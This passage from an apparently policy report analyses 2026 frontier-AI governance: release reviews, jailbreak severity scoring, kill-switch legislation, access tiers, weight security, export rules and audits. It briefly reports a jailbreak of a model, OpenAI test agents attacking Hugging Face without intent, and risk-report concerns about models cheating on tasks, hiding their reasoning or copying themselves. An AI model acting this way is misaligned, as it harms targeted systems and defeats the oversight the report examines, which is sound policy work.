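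A statute could reduce these problems by limiting reviews to listed dangers, setting a deadline and giving companies a quick appeal to a judge. The Supreme Court required similar protections in 1965 where boards had to approve films before their release.

### Objections and replies

The best-supported objection is that the process is arbitrary. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico reproduced by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying the government had not hired the experts it needed. Officials can answer that they faced abilities no model had shown before and could not wait for perfect rules. That excuses some improvisation in June, but it does not explain why the framework completed in August remains unpublished.

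Part of the difficulty is that governments and companies have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four questions, and is developing the idea with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond the tools already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
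- How easily could someone else find it?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these if, as Anthropic says, existing models could do the same work. A government should not simply adopt a scale the industry wrote for itself. But with even an imperfect public scale, both sides would have had to say in June which fact they disagreed about.

Favouritism is harder to prove. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and some critics saw the June letter as part of that dispute. The limit on OpenAI, which had no such dispute, suggests that officials were also worried about the technology. But Anthropic lost a product that was already on sale, while OpenAI kept 20 customers and soon gained the rest. The difference could reflect a grudge, or only that Anthropic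 had turned down an earlier request.

The more lasting problem is that secrecy lets officials play favourites without leaving evidence. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the other party. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but under the present arrangement officials would not have to announce or explain their choice. Choosing customers also affects companies that have nothing to do with AI safety, because a bank on the list can use the new model weeks before its competitors.

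The delays so far have been short. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview. Both periods were shorter than the 30 days of government access that Order 14409 allows for. Developers often choose to release models in stages anyway. A two-week delay is a minor drawback if it lets defenders fix serious flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them.

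Withdrawing a model is more disruptive than delaying its release, because customers have already built their work around it. On 12 June the partners using Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost access along with everyone else. If the withdrawal was meant to give defenders time, it worked against that aim by taking away one of their best tools, and the government partly corrected the mistake on 26 June by restoring access for selected organisations.

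Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A delay of two or three weeks is unlikely to decide that competition, and the greater harm is the loss of foreign customers' trust. A German hospital or an Indian software company learned in June that the US government could cut off an American model on a Friday evening. It may now keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve, because no government can switch that off remotely.

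The counterargument is that an unsafe release can also help rivals. If Chinese intelligence could use a jailbroken Fable 5 to break into American networks, preventing that would justify a short loss of sales. This argument depends on the model offering something that foreigners cannot already get, which Anthropic disputed.

### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and does not rule out that the action against Mythos was legitimate. He wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. He describes two bills from the summer of 2026 as early attempts at some of this.

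The FRONTIER Act, the incident-reporting bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would give officials evidence for release decisions, but a reporting duty alone does not let them stop a release. The draft the bill was based on also covered transparency and security testing for frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN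 INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists two kinds of event that could lead to an order: a loss of control, and unintended conduct by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, a much lower threshold than California's for catastrophic harm. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. CISA would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count.

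A company without a working kill switch could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and a company that defied an order could face up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The larger penalty would ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but a company that earned $100 million a day could pay it for some time.

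The bill would probably not have applied to Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers had deliberately steered the model and nobody had been hurt. It fits the Hugging Face attack better: *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. But Tom's Hardware describes the shutdown power as applying to deployed models, and OpenAI's agents were still in testing. The attack had also ended six days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so a shutdown order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

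Supporters such as Americans for Responsible Innovation call the bill a commonsense safeguard. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals of this kind leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified. The loss-of-control definition, at least as Rozen summarises it, is broad enough to cover an agent that mistakenly deletes a customer's files, and CISA would have to exclude such cases. A shutdown can also cause harm if hospitals or utilities depend on the model, which is a good reason to let officials order a slowdown first.

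The bill would leave the release decision with the developer, since officials could act only after an incident. Acting then may be enough to limit the damage from a model served over the internet, but a shutdown order would do little about a model whose weights are already public.

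## Who may use a model and who may hold its weights

A developer that decides to release a model must also decide who gets it and in what form. For example, Anthropic offered one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different terms for the public and for a few partners.

### Four separate controls

A developer can decide separately who may query a model, which safeguards are active, which countries it serves and who may copy the weights.

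| Control | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users only | Anonymous misuse | Misuse by an approved user, or by someone who steals that user's login |
| Safeguards that block dangerous requests | Most misuse by ordinary customers | A jailbreak, or an attack split into harmless-looking requests |
| Limits by country or nationality | Open use by customers in a barred country | Use through a front company, or misuse by people at home |
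| Restricted copying of weights | Use that the developer cannot monitor or stop | Harm done through the developer's own service |

The first three controls depend on the fourth. Someone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards and serve anyone in any country.

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop customers from copying some of its abilities. They can train a smaller model on its answers, a method called distillation. American officials increasingly accuse Chinese companies of doing this, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

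Limits by country are easier to apply than limits by nationality. A company can check a customer's billing address and internet connection, but neither shows which passport an employee holds. Anthropic could therefore apply the June ban on foreign nationals only by switching the models off for everyone.

Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that after Fable 5 returned in July, it passed some security questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and users complained that it censored basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding. Testing whether a security flaw is real can look just like an attack, so security staff need a version with fewer safeguards. The developer can offer that version safely only if it knows who they are.

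### Staged release and Project Glasswing

In 2023, the UK government advised developers to start with small, reversible deployments. It put internal use at the small end of the range and publication of the weights, which is irreversible, at the other. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models have gone through five stages, some of which overlapped.

1. **Internal use.** In the weeks before April 2026, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws.
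2. **Government access.** Anthropic discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials, and the UK AISI tested it. Order 14409 later set a maximum of 30 days for the American version of this stage.
3. **Trusted partners.** Selected organisations received the model through Project Glasswing.
4. **Verified professionals.** Since October, security teams and individual researchers have been able to apply for access.
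5. **The general public.** Anyone can use the Fable models, which have stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the partner programme on 7 April. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. They could search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

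The programme was meant to give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. A head start helps only if patches reach users before attackers get a similar model, so early access may be more useful to the people who repair software than to another team that searches for flaws.

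The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a rural hospital would affect far fewer, although the hospital's defences may be much weaker than a bank's. The hospital benefits indirectly if its software suppliers are partners, but they cannot fix a badly configured server at the hospital.

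Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, far more than it could select by hand. In August it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a separate security product, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October it opened a larger, three-tier scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

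| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

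Glasswing's members moved to the top tier. Individual applicants show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Companies that want either of the upper tiers must carry out background checks, control the devices their staff use, and provide evidence of their expertise, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Security firms need separate approval to use the models on client work.

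Anthropic relies on applicants' own statements for many of these precautions, though its software enforces some of them. For example, organisations using the API in the top two tiers must disable the access keys that a thief could copy. Anthropic also normally keeps users' data to look for misuse. These checks make it harder for a criminal to get access and easier to trace one who does, but they would not stop a trusted employee from attacking someone until the monitoring caught it.

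By the end of 2026, Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the two are again the same model with different safeguards. Approved life scientists can also apply for Mythos through a separate programme.

### The government's part in choosing partners

Until June 2026, developers chose their own early users. OpenAI had a programme called Daybreak, which was similar to Glasswing. Section 3(b)(iii) of Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, would let developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for covered models. The stated aims are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

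The order has no application procedure or appeal, and it does not specify who makes the final decision if the company and the officials disagree. Section 2(c)(iii) comes closest to a criterion for choosing trusted partners. It directs the Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But nothing in the order connects this list with the choice of partners.

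In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models. One said that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts. The report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also quotes a White House official who denied that the administration approves releases. A source expected the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to approve partners, but the order does not give it that role.

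Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". The published rules for the two lower tiers mention no such review, so most security teams can apply without officials examining their applications.

The administration does not plan to publish its list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The Federation of American Scientists objects that without established criteria nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. A rejected utility, for example, cannot tell whether it needs to improve its security.

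Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction. But The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* quotes him warning that so much discretion could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The choice of partners also puts pressure on developers. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that it turns participation into a competitive asset. If a developer stays out, its rivals' customers may have the government's approval while its own do not.

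Keeping the names secret is reasonable, since a published list would show hackers whose logins are worth stealing. That does not justify keeping the criteria secret, because a standard can work without being confidential. Anthropic, for example, publishes detailed conditions for each of its tiers.

The Federation wants NIST to consult the directors of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria that judge an organisation by the work it does. For example, a small electricity company with no political connections might qualify because it runs part of the grid and employs people who can fix the vulnerabilities the model finds.

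Published criteria would not settle every case. If 5,000 organisations qualified and a developer could supervise only 200, someone would still have to rank them. Officials could also apply unwritten tests unless they had to give reasons for each refusal.

### Allied governments and foreign customers

America's allies had uneven access even before the June ban. In May, the EU had no access to Mythos, although OpenAI had just shared its own cybersecurity model with EU authorities, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. When Glasswing later expanded, NATO and the EU's ENISA were among those given access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

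Ten days later, the ban on foreign nationals ended that arrangement. Accounts differ on whether ENISA had started using a Mythos model or had only agreed to. The EU had to negotiate with the White House to regain access to a private company's product. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

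IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* criticises the ban for sorting people by nationality rather than by the threat they pose. For example, the ban shut out a French engineer defending a power station. A nationality rule makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, but a rule barring only users linked to hostile states would have let the engineer keep access.

Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* called the suspension a "kill switch" that had become real.

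The US administration also asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the UK AISI, but it had dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British testing before release therefore depends on the US government's tolerance as well as the developers' consent.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over allies' access before another sudden cut-off. It points out that the United States also needs allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which supply essential parts of the chip industry.

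### Protecting the weights

Restrictions on users are worth little if someone steals the weights. The British paper warned that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, so a developer might need strong security before its own staff use them. The UK government listed eight security practices, which included:

- keeping track of where weights and other valuable files are, and protecting each according to its value;
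- checking that suppliers meet the same security standards;
- monitoring systems for signs of attack and rehearsing the response;
- screening staff according to their role, and making the board responsible for security.

It also advised developers to let outside testers use a model through an interface that prevents them from copying it, because every downloaded copy gives thieves another target. The paper did not specify how capable an attacker the defences should stop.

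*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, offers a scale that grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
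| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To reach a high security level, a company has to not only buy better software but also reduce the number of people and machines that can access the weights, which slows research. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

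Laws since then have required security without specifying a level. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk and the infrastructure they run on. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, and the list must include at least criminal outsiders and insiders. The Code's measures include encrypting stored weights, limiting who can access them and guarding against a model copying itself to outside systems. The Code exempts models less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little from them.

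California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or its own staff. New York's law takes the same approach, and the Illinois requirement for safety frameworks starts in 2028. A company can comply by promising only modest security and delivering it.

Officials and customers would learn much more from a published RAND security level than from a general description. But a company that admitted it had only reached SL2 would encourage better-equipped thieves, so it might reasonably disclose its level only to the regulator.

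### Export rules for weights

Governments can also forbid a company to send weights abroad. The US Commerce Department first did this under President Biden in January 2025, with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied places. It exempted published weights, and closed models weaker than the best open model.

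The rule controlled copies of a model, not remote use. An American company could let a foreign customer use a model on a server in Virginia, but it might need a licence to install the same model in a data centre in the customer's country. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic also covered remote use.

Most of the rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Most of the dispute was over the rule's restrictions on AI chip exports, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about whether controlling weights alone would have worked.

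China's draft export controls, proposed on 16 October 2026, make a similar distinction. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, app or programming interface. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

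The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

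If simplified licensing applies to new open releases, Chinese officials could still delay or refuse the publication of a model they considered too valuable or too dangerous to share. Foreign companies that chose Chinese open models after the June ban would keep the copies they had, but they might not get the next version.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the copies other people hold, see how they are used or repair their safeguards. Users can also train their copies to do things that the original would not.

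Axios reported in August 2026 that the American review framework, which covers only closed models, expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese open models, including one that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That might protect a bank from a badly secured model, but it would not stop a criminal from running a copy at home.

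A developer cannot change a model after publishing it, so it has to take precautions beforehand. The British paper suggested removing dangerous material from the training data. Moonshot did this before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

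The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. A model that learns to write and debug software also learns much of what a hacker needs, and a developer cannot remove that knowledge without ruining the model as a product for programmers.

Filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data. This did little damage to the models' other abilities, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

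There are several strong arguments for openness. Outside researchers can examine a model's weights without the developer's permission, and the British paper accepted that such benefits may sometimes outweigh the risks. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Small security teams do not have to persuade a company or a government that they deserve access, and no official in Washington or Beijing can take away a copy they already have. Open models also limit the power of the few companies that sell closed ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

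Supporters also argue that governments should judge an open model by how much danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took this view in a 2024 report on open weights. The report found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

The argument is sound, but the evidence has changed since 2024. CNBC reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Releasing an open model that can do what a company still restricts to vetted users gives everyone that ability before defenders have finished their repairs. But keeping one more model closed achieves little if comparable models are already open.

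Staged release can also help, because a developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot waited 12 days before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A gap of several months would give software makers more time to use the model to find and patch flaws in their software, but the developer would risk losing users to a competitor that published sooner.

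## How governments check that developers comply

Nearly every procedure described so far depends on information from the developer being supervised. The developer decides whether an event counts as an incident, writes the report on its own model, and keeps the logs that might contradict that report. Officials who only read what developers send them will notice if a document is missing, but they will rarely notice that its contents are misleading.

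California's SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group said enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Other checks exist or are on their way, and they differ mostly in how far someone outside the company can see.

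| Check | Who performs it | What they can see | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The public reads it; the state attorney general enforces it | What the company publishes, minus redactions | A fine |
| Report on internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary written by the company | A fine |
| Voluntary outside review | An evaluator such as METR | Whatever the company agrees to show | Public criticism |
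| Independent audit | An outside auditor, in Illinois from 2028 | The company's records | An adverse audit report |
| Whistleblowing | Employees | Whatever their jobs show them | An investigation |
| EU enforcement | The AI Office | Documents and the model itself | A fine, or restriction or recall of the model |
| Lawsuit | A state attorney general and a court | Documents and testimony | A court order |

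### Holding companies to their own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

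Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that the state sets no minimum standard for the framework's content. New York's law is almost identical. This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before staff can use it, it breaks the law by testing one model a week late. It could hardly break the law if it had promised only to test "as appropriate".

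Public comparison pushes companies to promise more, since a journalist or customer can compare two frameworks and ask why one is less thorough. It does little to reveal whether companies keep those promises.

### Reports on internal use

Companies use their best models internally before anyone outside can examine them, so California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement.

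The contents are mostly up to the company. Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice together. It covers two dangers, a model that misbehaves and an employee who misuses one, and for each it asks about means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, this would include:

- the results of tests of its abilities, including whether it can reason without revealing what it is doing;
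- any record of it cheating on tasks or misbehaving when given the chance;
- the systems it can reach inside the company, and how well monitoring works there.

The details about employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because they could guide a malicious insider.

The AI Act does not settle whether the EU's rules apply to internal use, but companies that have signed the Code must tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

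Companies sometimes report embarrassing facts about themselves. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The disclosure is creditable, but the company's own controls missed the gap for most of a year, and no outsider could have noticed it.

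### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The same August report shows what an outside reader can add. In the published text, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". That number matters because it is close to a threshold in the company's safety framework. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

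Anthropic let METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

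In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it by November. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

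So the public report understated the acceleration, though probably not in a way that would violate a ban on false statements. The public sentence matched Anthropic's private judgement that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it omitted how close the call was.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on a wider study of the company's research, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR disclosed in the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

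Anthropic redacted the details because it thought they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement because METR does not sell the models, but readers still cannot check the redacted details themselves.

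Anthropic's reason also applies only to publication, because an official bound by confidentiality could read the evidence without passing it to a competitor. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic took place on different terms. For one published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. In May, METR had reviewed an earlier report from February and found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that the company's own evidence was inadequate, and it agreed with that report's conclusion that the risk was very low only because of evidence from elsewhere.

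### Independent audits

Companies can decline these reviews, but they cannot decline an audit required by law. Illinois is the first American state to require audits of large frontier developers, which must take place every year from 2028. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the state's later law, SB 53, does not require them.

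In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor looks for proof that the company kept each promise in its safety framework. Suppose a company has promised to test models for hacking ability before staff use them. Even an auditor with no expertise in hacking can compare the date on the test results with the date when the first employee got access. If the test came later, the company broke its promise.

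Judging whether a test was any good is much harder than checking that it was done. The auditor needs specialists and access to the model, and must be willing to tell a client that its reasoning is weak. METR did this kind of work in its May review, which covered a survey that would have passed if the auditor had checked only that it existed.

Yearly audits are also too infrequent for an industry that changes this quickly. On METR's main measure, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the past year as would have taken two years at the earlier pace. An auditor who arrives in January may spend weeks examining a model that the company has already replaced. An extra review whenever a company starts using a much more capable model internally would help more than a second yearly audit on a fixed date.

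### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about problems that a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or make them sign an agreement not to report.

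A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

The law doesn't cover many people who might notice a problem, such as contractors or engineers on other teams. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report a suspected breach of the law, but many dangers in AI involve no such breach. New York relies on its general labour law, which covers reports of both illegal acts and substantial dangers to public safety. In the EU, the rules that protect whistleblowers in other fields have also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs its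 own anonymous reporting channel.

None of California's protected recipients is an independent evaluator, an omission that became more important in October.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

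OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the specific reasons.

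The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the researchers denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of a new model, and wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

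Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more secrets. Whoever is right, an employee who sees METR's main contact escorted from the building, with no public explanation, may answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

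SB 53 might not help an employee in Korbak's position. It would protect a report to a manager about a catastrophic risk, but not a frank conversation with an outside auditor such as METR. A state that relies on outside auditors could also protect what employees tell them, at least for information that falls within the audit.

### The EU AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use a series of powers against providers of general-purpose models, so its AI Office does not have to wait for a company to volunteer information.

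1. **Demand information.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over documents and answer questions.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the documents are not enough, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code.
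3. **Require changes.** Under Article 93, it can tell the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fine the provider.** Article 101 covers breaches of the Act, and also false or incomplete answers and a refusal to give access to the model.

That last provision addresses the shortage of independent information. A company that misleads the office commits a separate offence, regardless of the facts about its model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a danger, so an investigation can begin without a report from the company.

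The Commission's powers have other limits. It must show a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Officials also have to suspect a problem before they know which documents to request.

### Fines

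| | Maximum fine | Who seeks or imposes it | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through a court | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general, through a court | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

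California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a forbidden statement or not following its own framework. The smallest companies it can fine have revenue of just over $500 million a year, so they take in $1 million every 18 hours. A company with revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in under half an hour. The EU could fine that company up to $600 million, about eleven days' revenue.

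New York's legislature approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million when it rewrote the law to resemble California's.

A small fine can still matter, because a finding that a company broke its own safety promises would worry its customers and investors, and private plaintiffs could quote it. Fines could also add up, because California's limit applies to each violation. But a company that thought only about money would pay the fine if following the framework would delay a major launch by a month.

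### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

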